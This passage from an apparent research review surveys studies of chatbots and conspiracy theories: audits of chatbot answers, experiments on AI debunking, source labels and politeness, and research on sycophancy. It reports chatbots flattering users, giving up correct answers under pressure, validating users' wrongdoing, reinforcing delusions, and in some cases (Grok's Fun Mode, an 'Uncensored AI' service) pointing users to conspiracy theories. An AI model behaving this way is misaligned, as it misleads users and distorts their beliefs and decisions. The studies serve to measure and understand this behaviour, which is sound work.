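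Most answers called the theory a conspiracy theory and gave facts against it. The chatbots countered the theory in 78 percent of replies to leading questions and 73 percent of replies to neutral ones, so leading questions did not produce worse answers. Perplexity did best overall. Gemini often refused to answer, giving a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on politics.

Grok's "Fun Mode", which its makers described as edgy, did worst. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked and left the question open. It also directed users to websites promoting the theory that 9/11 was an inside job. According to a summary by FitzGerald, it offered to create images of conspiratorial scenes.

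Every chatbot did relatively badly on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, by the researchers' standards. FitzGerald and colleagues marked an answer down for "bothsidesing" if it presented conspiracy theories on equal terms with the official account. One such answer, from ChatGPT, mentioned the CIA before Lee Harvey Oswald, although it then said there was no concrete evidence of CIA involvement. Marking it down for this seems harsh, particularly as the researchers acknowledge that real questions about the assassination remain open. They worry that such answers could lead users to other conspiracy theories, but the study did not measure anyone's beliefs.

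Those chatbots are now obsolete, and newer tests on related subjects are fairly reassuring. In June 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six current models with leading questions based on false or misleading election claims, including claims about voting machines and tampering with voter rolls. No model endorsed the claims in more than 4 percent of its English answers (2 out of 50). Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers 22 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 18 percent.

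Recent propaganda was harder for the chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and the monitoring company NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia since December 2025. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search engines left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did.

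Single questions from an anonymous user are an easy test, though, because a believer may argue back for an hour. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another AI playing the user. Some were about conspiracy theories on vaccines, UFOs and weather control, and others involved delusions or pseudoscience. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour (flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice) per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still rarely pushed back.

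The same study is a reason for caution about most other audits. Researchers usually test models through the connection companies provide for software developers, because it is cheaper than typing into the app. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through that connection as in the app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. When Kirgis and colleagues retested the same developer version two months later, its behaviour had reversed. The election audit used the developer connection for five of its six models, so voters using the apps may get different answers.

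A chatbot's answers can also depend on what it knows about the user. The Nerve's *A solid line-up of truth-tellers* (2025) reports a test by the campaign group Global Witness in which Grok gave climate conspiracy theories to an invented user who appeared to distrust science. An audit that uses only blank accounts would miss this.

Some chatbots also promote conspiracy theories more or less by design. DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa*, a Romanian report on findings by NewsGuard and Euronews, describes Uncensored AI, a service advertised as free of filters. The chatbot claimed that Israeli agents had killed Charlie Kirk and that Trump had staged the attempts on his own life, although it sometimes gave a more balanced answer when asked the same question again. American influencers, three of whom have a combined 3.4 million followers on X, posted screenshots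 of its answers to support these theories. Their followers see a single answer that an influencer selected, so the experiments on conversations are weak evidence of how persuasive it is.

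## Whether it helps to be a machine, and to be polite

Besides knowing more about the evidence, a debunking chatbot has no obvious stake in the dispute and doesn't lose its temper, unlike an argumentative relative. After the 2024 conspiracy experiments, Costello often heard that people had changed their minds because no human was involved. Nautilus quotes the psychologist and poker champion Annie Duke, who suspected that participants were more open-minded because they were "not arguing with a human being" they might see as an opponent.

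This idea combines two explanations. The neutrality explanation is that people accept a machine's arguments because it seems to have no agenda. The politeness explanation is that the chatbot doesn't attack or shame people, so they can concede without embarrassment. A speaker can have one quality without the other, since a political party's chatbot can be polite and a neutral expert can be rude.

### What each explanation predicts

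Suppose a resident who blames the new bus lanes for traffic jams talks to a chatbot that defends the lanes. If the chatbot persuades because it seems neutral, the same messages should work less well under a council official's name, or once the resident learns that the council set up the chatbot to defend the lanes. If it persuades because it is polite, neither change should matter much, but a version that calls the resident ignorant should do badly even with the same facts.

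Fear of losing face complicates these predictions. People may mind being corrected by a machine less than by a person, because a machine won't think less of them. Labeling a message as human would then make it less persuasive even if nobody thought machines were neutral, and rudeness would do more damage coming from a person. Both explanations also imply that a neutral, friendly chatbot should keep much of its persuasive effect when it offers few facts.

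Older research does not settle which label should be more persuasive. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, cites Logg and colleagues (2019) on "algorithm appreciation", a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a human's, and Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's. The same person can show both. Someone may prefer a navigation app to a passenger's directions, but stop using the app after a wrong turn they would have forgiven the passenger. Neither finding applies neatly to a chatbot that argues, because an algorithm that produces an estimate isn't designed to change anyone's mind.

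Research on news gives more reason to expect an advantage for machines. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, cite studies in which Republicans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when the label credited an AI, and one in which corrections about COVID-19 provoked less motivated reasoning when attributed to an AI than to a human expert. But Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, points to some evidence that people find AI-written messages more persuasive than human ones only until they learn who wrote them. A reader can also think a fact-check is unbiased without believing it, so showing whether the label persuades requires an experiment that measures beliefs.

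### One chatbot under two labels

Boissin and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. They then had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. The researchers described the model, at random, as either an AI tool or an "expert". They also varied its tone by telling it to write much as a person would in some conversations.

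Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on the 100-point scale, and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a statistically significant difference, alone or in combination.

Participants who were told their partner was an "expert" were not explicitly told it was human. In comments at the end, 45 percent of them described their partner in terms that implied a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If many participants suspected an AI, the label was less likely to make a difference. The result stayed the same when Boissin and colleagues excluded those who suspected an AI, although those people may differ from the rest in other ways.

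A nonsignificant difference can mean that the label doesn't matter or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. The 5.1-point gap between conspiracy theories and other beliefs had a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The comparison of labels splits the same participants into two groups, so its margin should be similar if the groups were about equal in size. That implies a standard error of about 1.2 points (2.4 ÷ 1.96). An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 3.4 points.

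Across both kinds of belief, the average fall was a little under 8 points. If the label had halved the chatbot's effect, the experiment would probably have detected this, but it would more likely than not have missed a reduction of a quarter, or about 2 points. For conspiracy theories alone, with 506 participants, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was closer to 4.6 points.

Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favours the model without label or tone by more than 500,000 to 1. This is weaker evidence about the label than its size suggests, because the rejected model has six extra terms, for the label, the tone and all their combinations, and the Bayes factor penalises each one. If the six contributed equally, each would account for a factor of about 9, which is reasonable evidence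 against a large effect of the label but doesn't rule out an effect of 1 or 2 points.

### When a human label did better

Goel had participants talk to ChatGPT about false beliefs for five rounds or five minutes, and told each of them that they were talking to a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. The conversations reduced certainty on average under all three labels. The expert label increased the change in belief, but the ChatGPT label did not. Part of the difference may be due to the word "expert", since people can value expertise without preferring humans.

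Ballot and colleagues chose human labels that carried less authority. They recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. In the two debunking groups, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory for three rounds. One group knew it was an AI. The researchers told the other group that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, they used backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote the messages in both groups to sound human, so the style did not depend on the label.

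Belief fell by 7.1 points under the AI label and by about 12.9 under the human labels, a difference of 5.9 points (margin of error 2.6 to 9.2). Boissin and colleagues should have been able to detect a gap that large, so a difference in precision alone doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ.

But this gap may be overstated. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 182 in that group. They did not screen the AI group in an equivalent way, so its sceptics stayed in. If the 87 had been kept and had not changed their minds, the average fall under the human label would have been about 8.8 points, and its lead over the AI label only 1.7. If they had changed as much as the people in the AI group, the lead would have been about 4 points. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and starting belief, but the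 researchers did not compare how trusting they were.

The rewriting may also have made the AI less persuasive. It made the messages less polite and less careful to avoid conflict. People may tolerate that from a student but find it odd in a chatbot. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Boissin and colleagues found no interaction between tone and label. They suspect instead that people have become warier of chatbots, and are especially wary of them on health matters. They cite research in which people resisted algorithms more when the stakes in health care were high, and trusted medical advice less when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

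None of the three experiments found that a chatbot persuades more when people know it is a machine, and in two of them a human label made it more persuasive. Boissin cautioned in an interview with Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the perceived source of a message may still matter in other settings.

The experiment by Ballot and colleagues partly supports the neutrality explanation. Participants who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more, although participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. The researchers estimate that this difference in perceived neutrality accounts for 3.9 of the 5.9 points. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being convinced may have partly shaped them.

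### Announcing the chatbot's agenda

A more direct test is to remove the chatbot's apparent neutrality before it says anything. *Just the Facts* does this in two of the eight arms of its main experiment, in which 1,290 people who each believed a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4.

| Arm | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
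| Adversarial | The instructions presented the conversation as a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated their belief before listing their evidence | 10.3 |
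| No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

The effect was clearly weaker only in the No Facts arm. The researchers used the Abstracted Summary and Belief-First Rating arms to test whether their way of measuring belief had caused the fall, and apparently it had not.

Telling believers that the AI was their opponent in a debate did not help them resist it. Costello told Nautilus that he and his colleagues had included the debate so that the machine would not seem unbiased. The result is a little surprising, because in the timed debates with GPT-4, people who had to argue for a side tended to become more attached to it.

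The small size of the groups limits these conclusions. Most had about 130 participants, and each comparison with the baseline had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is well over half the AI's persuasive effect. In the overt group, which was told about the AI's aim, the effect was an estimated 1.8 points smaller than in the baseline group, with a margin of error from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. Telling people about the aim could therefore have removed a third of the AI's effect without the experiment detecting it.

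A larger experiment did find a loss of roughly that size, after a more damaging announcement. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, for example that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. The model had to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. A stronger version added true information about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump for Democrats or Nancy Pelosi for Republicans.

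Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced the effect by 28 percent (margin of error 16 to 40 percent). Among people who had agreed strongly with the misconception, 34.4 percent reversed their view without a warning and 22.1 percent did so after the stronger warning.

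Another group read only that AI systems can be biased and that users should not treat them as a final authority. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly compared with this general caution. People are apparently less persuaded by a chatbot they think favours their opponents than by one they think is merely fallible. The conversations suggest that participants resisted by arguing back. After the stronger warning, they wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of having stopped paying attention.

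The two experiments are compatible. A 28 percent loss in *Just the Facts* would be about 3 points, well within the margin of error for the overt arm. The announcements also had different content. Someone can know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them and still think it is honest, as people do with a doctor who wants them to stop smoking. That is harder when the chatbot seems to belong to the other party.

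The debunking effect was also larger among people who trusted AI more. The 2024 experiments had already shown some difference, and when Costello and colleagues pooled them with a newer one, the effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so people who trusted AI more may have changed their minds more for some other reason.

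Seeming neutral therefore appears to matter somewhat, but it can't be the main reason why chatbots persuade. In the bias experiment, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained after a warning written to make the chatbot seem biased. Most people who got no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. If politicians keep accusing AI companies of bias, chatbots may lose whatever benefit they now get from seeming neutral.

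### A chatbot that shows both sides

A chatbot can also try to appear neutral by presenting several viewpoints. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test of this by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and her colleagues. Dubey wanted to know whether people who distrust the mainstream media would accept a chatbot more readily. Her team's chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change. Four represented mainstream science and four alternative views, including arguments against climate action and stories that called climate change a hoax. Users chose at least four headlines and read a short summary of each.

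In the first study, the 84 people who strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general trusted Infobot more than the 93 who did not. They also liked it more and were more willing to use such a chatbot again. But the two groups hardly differed in their views on global warming, so the alternative headlines did not necessarily match what the conspiracy believers thought. A second study therefore compared 23 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the climate with 35 who did not, and the believers again trusted the chatbot more.

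Dubey's team suspects that believers trusted Infobot because it treated their views fairly. The studies can't confirm this, because every participant used the same balanced version. Believers might have trusted Infobot even more if it had shown only alternative stories, or they might simply like chatbots. Testing the effect of balance would require randomly assigning people to balanced and one-sided versions.

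Whether Infobot was neutral depends on what its headlines disagreed about. How fast a country should cut its emissions, and who should pay, are partly questions of values, and a neutral chatbot could reasonably present several answers. But whether climate change is a hoax is a question of fact, and the evidence is lopsided. Showing four headlines on each side treats both kinds of question alike. On the factual question this is false balance, and it may leave a reader thinking that scientists are evenly divided. Dubey raises the same worry, saying that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimise misinformation.

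Although Infobot presented both sides, people with strong conspiracy beliefs in the first study spent significantly less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones. They still opened about as many mainstream articles as the other group. They may have trusted Infobot partly because it let them skip what they disagreed with. A chatbot doesn't need to present both sides to be persuasive, since the debunking chatbots changed people's minds while arguing for one side throughout.

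### Pressure, face and condescension

The politeness explanation rests on two ideas from psychology. The first is reactance, or resistance to felt pressure. When someone insists that a resident must accept the bus lanes, the resident may feel that the decision is no longer their own, become annoyed, and look for counterarguments to regain control of it. The second is face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. Politeness theory divides face into a desire for approval and a desire for autonomy. A correction can threaten both by implying that the person was foolish and should think differently. People often respond by dismissing both the speaker and the message.

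Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to make people less defensive. They cite research in which people worried less about being judged by a computer, and in which computers that behaved less like people provoked less reactance.

They instead found that participants felt more pressure, and a slightly greater threat to their self-image, when they knew they were talking to an AI. Counterarguing did not differ clearly between the labels. Perceived threat to self-image did not predict how much people changed their minds once the analysis accounted for perceived neutrality and pressure. The same caution applies to these ratings, which were also given after the conversation, and the unusually blunt messages may have irritated people more when they came from a chatbot.

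A more direct test of politeness would change the chatbot's manner but keep its facts the same. Despite its name, the adversarial arm of *Just the Facts* changed what participants expected from the conversation, not how the model was supposed to treat them. Because none of the eight arms made the model rude, the experiment can't show whether a rude chatbot would have been as persuasive.

David Rand, one of the debunking researchers, described newer experiments to The Wall Street Journal. He and his colleagues made the model affirming, neutral or condescending, and told people they were talking to either an AI or an expert. An affirming manner worked no better than a neutral one. Condescension made the chatbot somewhat less persuasive when people knew it was an AI, but not when they thought it was an expert.

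If people mainly feared losing face in front of another person, condescension should have hurt the expert more. Perhaps people put up with arrogance from an expert but expect software to be helpful. The researchers had not yet written up these experiments, and Rand gave no figures, so it is unclear how large the difference was or how likely it was to be due to chance.

There is better evidence that a friendly manner isn't enough. In the No Facts arm, GPT-4 still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied more on stories, metaphors and appeals to empathy than in the baseline. Belief fell by 3.8 points, about a third of the usual effect. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment among people who only chatted about something else. The abstract of the 2025 draft by Costello and colleagues, which used a slightly different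 sample, reported no effect for this arm, while the later version reports a small but statistically significant fall.

A blunt approach without evidence achieves about as little. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues told one comparison group that the AI had identified their belief as a dangerous conspiracy theory, but gave no arguments. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by 9.3 compared with this bare statement. The statement alone therefore lowered belief by a little under 4 points on average, whereas strong reactance should have strengthened it.

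Much of an AI's persuasive effect also seems not to depend on a long, friendly exchange. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, even though one message leaves little room to build a relationship. The margin of error runs from 58 to 101 percent, so conversation may add a fair amount or nothing.

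### Listening without judging

Political canvassers have good reason to think that being considerate helps, because the long, non-judgemental conversations of deep canvassing have produced unusually lasting changes in attitude. Costello and colleagues note that some researchers consider respectful dialogue central to that success. They also mention motivational interviewing, in which counsellors help clients find their own reasons to change.

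But a canvasser who listens well usually also tells personal stories and argues for a policy, so researchers can't tell from a successful visit which of these changed the voter's mind. To isolate the effect of listening, they have to give everyone the same persuasive content and vary how attentively the canvasser listens. In the large study of video conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, attentive listening did not make the conversations more persuasive.

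The experiments with AI fit that finding. Models told to use deep canvassing were no more persuasive, and neither were human persuaders who relied on stories or listening. In *Just the Facts*, larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport. This evidence doesn't show that canvassers should stop listening, because a short typed exchange with a machine is a poor proxy for a visit from a neighbour.

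Boissin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can make people feel heard, but less so when it is labelled as AI. If feeling heard were a large part of why chatbots persuade, a human label should have made the chatbot more persuasive in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues.

### Getting people to talk at all

Even if an AI's manner adds nothing to its arguments, it could matter a great deal outside a paid study, where people choose whether to start a conversation and when to leave.

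In Rand's unpublished experiments, condescending experts persuaded as well as polite ones, but they made people less interested in talking to them. Suppose that 100 of a city's 1,000 opponents of bus lanes would talk to a polite persuader and only 60 to a condescending one, and that both persuaders lower opposition by 10 points among the people they talk to. Averaged over all 1,000 opponents, the polite persuader lowers opposition by 1 point and the condescending one by 0.6. The two would appear equally effective in an experiment that assigned everyone to a conversation.

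The source label may have a similar effect. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5 percent of people assigned to the "expert" left before the end, compared with 42.7 percent of those assigned to the AI. The label made no clear difference to how much belief changed. The AI's lower dropout rate is one of the few results that favour being a machine, but the experiment doesn't show why people left. They may have found an expert more intimidating or disliked what seemed to be a trick.

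People might also be more likely to return to an AI that appears neutral. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, participants given the stronger warning about political bias were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Infobot users with strong conspiracy beliefs were more willing than other users to use a news chatbot again. Both findings come from survey answers, and neither study checked whether anyone returned.

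Rabb and colleagues call engagement a central challenge for debunking chatbots, and suggest having people whom believers trust recommend the chatbots. They also worry that some believers will see the chatbot as part of the plot, and think that being open about its aims and instructions might help. Results from the overt arm of *Just the Facts* suggest that this openness would not make the chatbot much less persuasive once a conversation has begun, though it might discourage some people from starting one.

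To find out, researchers would have to offer the chatbot to believers without paying them to use it. They could randomly vary whether the invitation is warm or blunt and whether it mentions an AI, then record who starts a conversation and how long they stay. They would also have to measure belief later among everyone they invited, including those who ignored the invitation.

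## Why users trust a machine that agrees with them

A debunking chatbot has to tell people they are wrong, which makes some of them leave. A chatbot that agrees with its users avoids this problem. People tend to trust it more than one that contradicts them, and say they would use it again, even when its advice is no better. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits.

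### An ally who doesn't help

Suppose a resident wants the council to remove the bus lanes and asks a chatbot to check his letter of objection. He writes that car journeys now take 40 percent longer, but he timed them during two weeks of roadworks. The chatbot politely agrees that the lanes were a mistake and calls the letter clear and compelling, but doesn't mention the roadworks. The council's engineers immediately notice that he timed the journeys during the roadworks, and they dismiss the objection.

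The chatbot was polite, agreed with the resident and flattered him, but it did not help him send a letter that might work. A chatbot that defended the lanes and called the letter dull would have helped him more if it had pointed out the roadworks. Users can easily miss the difference between agreement and help, because a machine that agrees with them also seems to be working for them, an impression called personal alignment.

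A sycophantic answer can contradict what the user literally says and still validate the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the answer "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy.

A chatbot can also seem sycophantic without seeming very excited. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots about 2.2 standard deviations higher than restrained ones on uncritical agreement and 1.9 higher on obsequiousness, but only 0.5 higher on excitement.

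### How models learn to agree

After a chatbot's initial training, developers usually refine it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which replies people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

Raters can see at a glance whether a reply agrees with the user, but checking its facts takes work. Suppose two replies are equally accurate, and 55 out of 100 raters prefer the one that agrees. The second model learns from these choices to give agreement a slightly higher score. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the agreeing reply every time, not just 55 times in 100, so the chatbot can come to favour agreement much more strongly than the raters did.

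The classic evidence for this dates from 2023, when models were much less capable. Naveed and Fain (2026) recount in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* that Perez and colleagues found models often gave the answer that matched the user's stated view. Sharma and colleagues found that models dropped correct answers when users challenged them, and gave warmer feedback on work users said was their own. They also found that human preference data could favour replies that agreed with the user but were no more truthful. Training on human ratings is probably not the whole cause, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls it only part of the explanation.

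In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Sun and Wang, 2025, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*). OpenAI acknowledged that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had produced supportive but insincere replies. The public backlash suggests that people dislike blatant flattery, but it is weaker evidence about milder forms, which users may not notice.

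### How much current models agree

Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy in GPT-5.4-mini, a small 2026 model. They tested it with no added instructions (the baseline) and with three different sets. Under the objective instructions, the model had to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Under the soft instructions, it had to be supportive and criticise only gently, and under the hard instructions, it had to agree even if that meant getting facts wrong.

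| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Supported both sides of the same quarrel | Correct after repeated challenges | Correct on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 19% | 82% | 53% |
| Baseline | 50% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| Soft | 59% | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hard | 72% | 63% | 9% | 54% |

The last two columns use different sets of questions, so the drop between them is not meaningful. The instructions affected whether the model kept a correct answer when a user argued against it, but the last column shows that they hardly affected the model's knowledge.

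The baseline also matched users' stated opinions between 72 and 80 percent of the time on three sets of questions where a model unaffected by those opinions would score 50 percent. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the baseline's feedback became more positive in 95 percent of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure for the hard version was 90 percent, so the model didn't need instructions to echo a user's enthusiasm.

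Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had answered the same requests for advice. Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, which Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported as "49 percent more likely". The figure appears to be in percentage points. It is close to the average of two differences, 48 for general advice and 51 for posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The human rate on the Reddit posts was zero, so the 51 must be in percentage points. For general advice, the human rate was 39 percent, so the models' rate would be about 87 percent, more than twice as high.

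These rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, which were about three in ten of a typical model's replies to the general questions. The Reddit comparison is also harsher than it looks, because the researchers chose only posts where the community had blamed the writer. A model that disagreed with Reddit on the merits of some of those quarrels would count as sycophantic.

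Naveed and Fain's test avoids that problem by presenting the same conflict from each person's point of view and recording how often the model clears both of blame. The baseline did so in 25 percent of cases. The objective version still did so in 19 percent, perhaps because sometimes nobody is to blame, so by this measure the baseline was only modestly sycophantic.

### The ally and the judge

To see how sycophancy affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone or made them uncomfortable. Each participant discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that treated the participant's actions as reasonable and one that treated them as unjustified. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the full results for trust.

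| Rating after the conversation | Difference, approving minus disapproving version |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.03 |
| I should apologise or make amends | −0.49 |
| The replies were of high quality | +0.46 |
| The model is capable and reliable | +0.43 |
| The model is honest and well-meaning | +0.45 |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +0.61 |

All ratings are on scales of about seven points. Trust rose by a clear but modest 8 to 9 percent, a smaller effect than the one on how right people felt. The last row measures participants' intention to come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

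Participants described the approving version as objective about as often as the other version. One reason may be that sycophantic replies can sound detached. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) quotes a reply to a user who, for two years, had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed. According to the reply, these actions seemed to "stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A user could easily take this to mean that they were right, although the reply did not state it.

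The experiment's main weakness is that it had no neutral version. The researchers compared a version that took people's side with one they told to treat people's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore can't show how much of the difference in trust came from agreement raising trust and how much from disapproval lowering it.

Naveed and Fain's experiments include the ordinary model as a baseline. In the first, 200 people discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.52 lower than the baseline on trust, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.78 lower on respect. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these.

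Disagreement therefore seems to reduce trust, while making an already agreeable model agree more adds little trust. However, with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that the instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

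Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's tone affects how much people trust it but not how they judge a conflict. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked 804 people to imagine being in one of four conflicts and read a reply written in either a warm or a machine-like style. The style made no difference to how right people felt they were, but it did affect how honest and well-meaning the model seemed. Warmth helped mainly when the reply was critical, so making an honest chatbot friendlier might recover some of the trust it loses.

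A less agreeable assistant can also annoy people and get lower ratings without helping them more. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average on a scale from 0 to 5, and their final quality did not differ clearly between versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for the baseline. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and another AI scored the emails.

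Most of these experiments involve one short session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks. The studies compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives, and two also included one that challenged the user. All versions had the same instructions on tone, which makes this a better test of the effect of agreement. The sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and raised their self-esteem, but over time they found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. If this finding holds, some users may come to rely on an agreeable chatbot partly because talking to their friends is less satisfying by comparison.

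### Sharing an opinion without giving way

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when a machine agrees with someone by coincidence. They measured the views of a thousand British adults, then had each discuss a proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. The model was randomly assigned a fixed position for or against the proposal. Because it did not adapt to anyone, the experiment separates the effect of a shared opinion from the effect of a model changing its position to match the user's.

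People trusted the model more when it happened to share their view, and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. The effect on trust was fairly small. People whose opinions matched the model's one standard deviation more closely trusted it about 0.22 standard deviations more. The researchers also made the model either extroverted or introverted, but matching the participant's personality did not help. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

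Participants also rated the model as more persuasive when they agreed with it, but their opinions moved further towards its position when they disagreed. Part of this difference in movement is unavoidable, since someone who already favours higher taxes has less room to move in that direction. But Eder and colleagues note that only 3 percent of participants had reached the end of the scale, so its limit is unlikely to be the main reason.

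Another possible reason is chance variation in the ratings. Someone who gives an unusually strong answer the first time will tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. This drift looks like persuasion if the model disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. The experiment had no control group that chatted about something else, which would have shown how large the drift was. The debunking experiments did have such groups, though, and people in those experiments changed their minds after talking to a machine that contradicted them, so trust and persuasion evidently don't always go together.

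When agreement affects opinions, it mostly makes people surer of what they already think. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. The first experiment split 1,083 participants among four kinds of conversation, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three were about gun control, with GPT-4o told to validate the person's view, told to question it, or given no instructions. The fourth was about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

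Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the opposite. People also preferred the sycophantic chatbots and more often chose to use them. After talking to one, they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although both had instructions to take a side.

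The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most useful for explaining these effects. Rathje and colleagues split both kinds of chatbot into versions that gave facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation was the main cause of enjoyment. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly through factual claims. People seem to return to chatbots that agree with them because they enjoy the validation, and the one-sided facts they get there harden their views.

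However, an AI that agrees with people does not necessarily drive them apart on everything. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who leaned towards opposite choices talked to a measurably sycophantic AI. Afterwards, their estimates of what other participants would choose were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. The participants apparently learned something about other people from the conversation.

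### When praise arouses suspicion

Sun and Wang separated flattery from agreement in an experiment about self-driving cars. Each of the 224 participants talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version either adopted the participant's view or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how authentic the model seemed.

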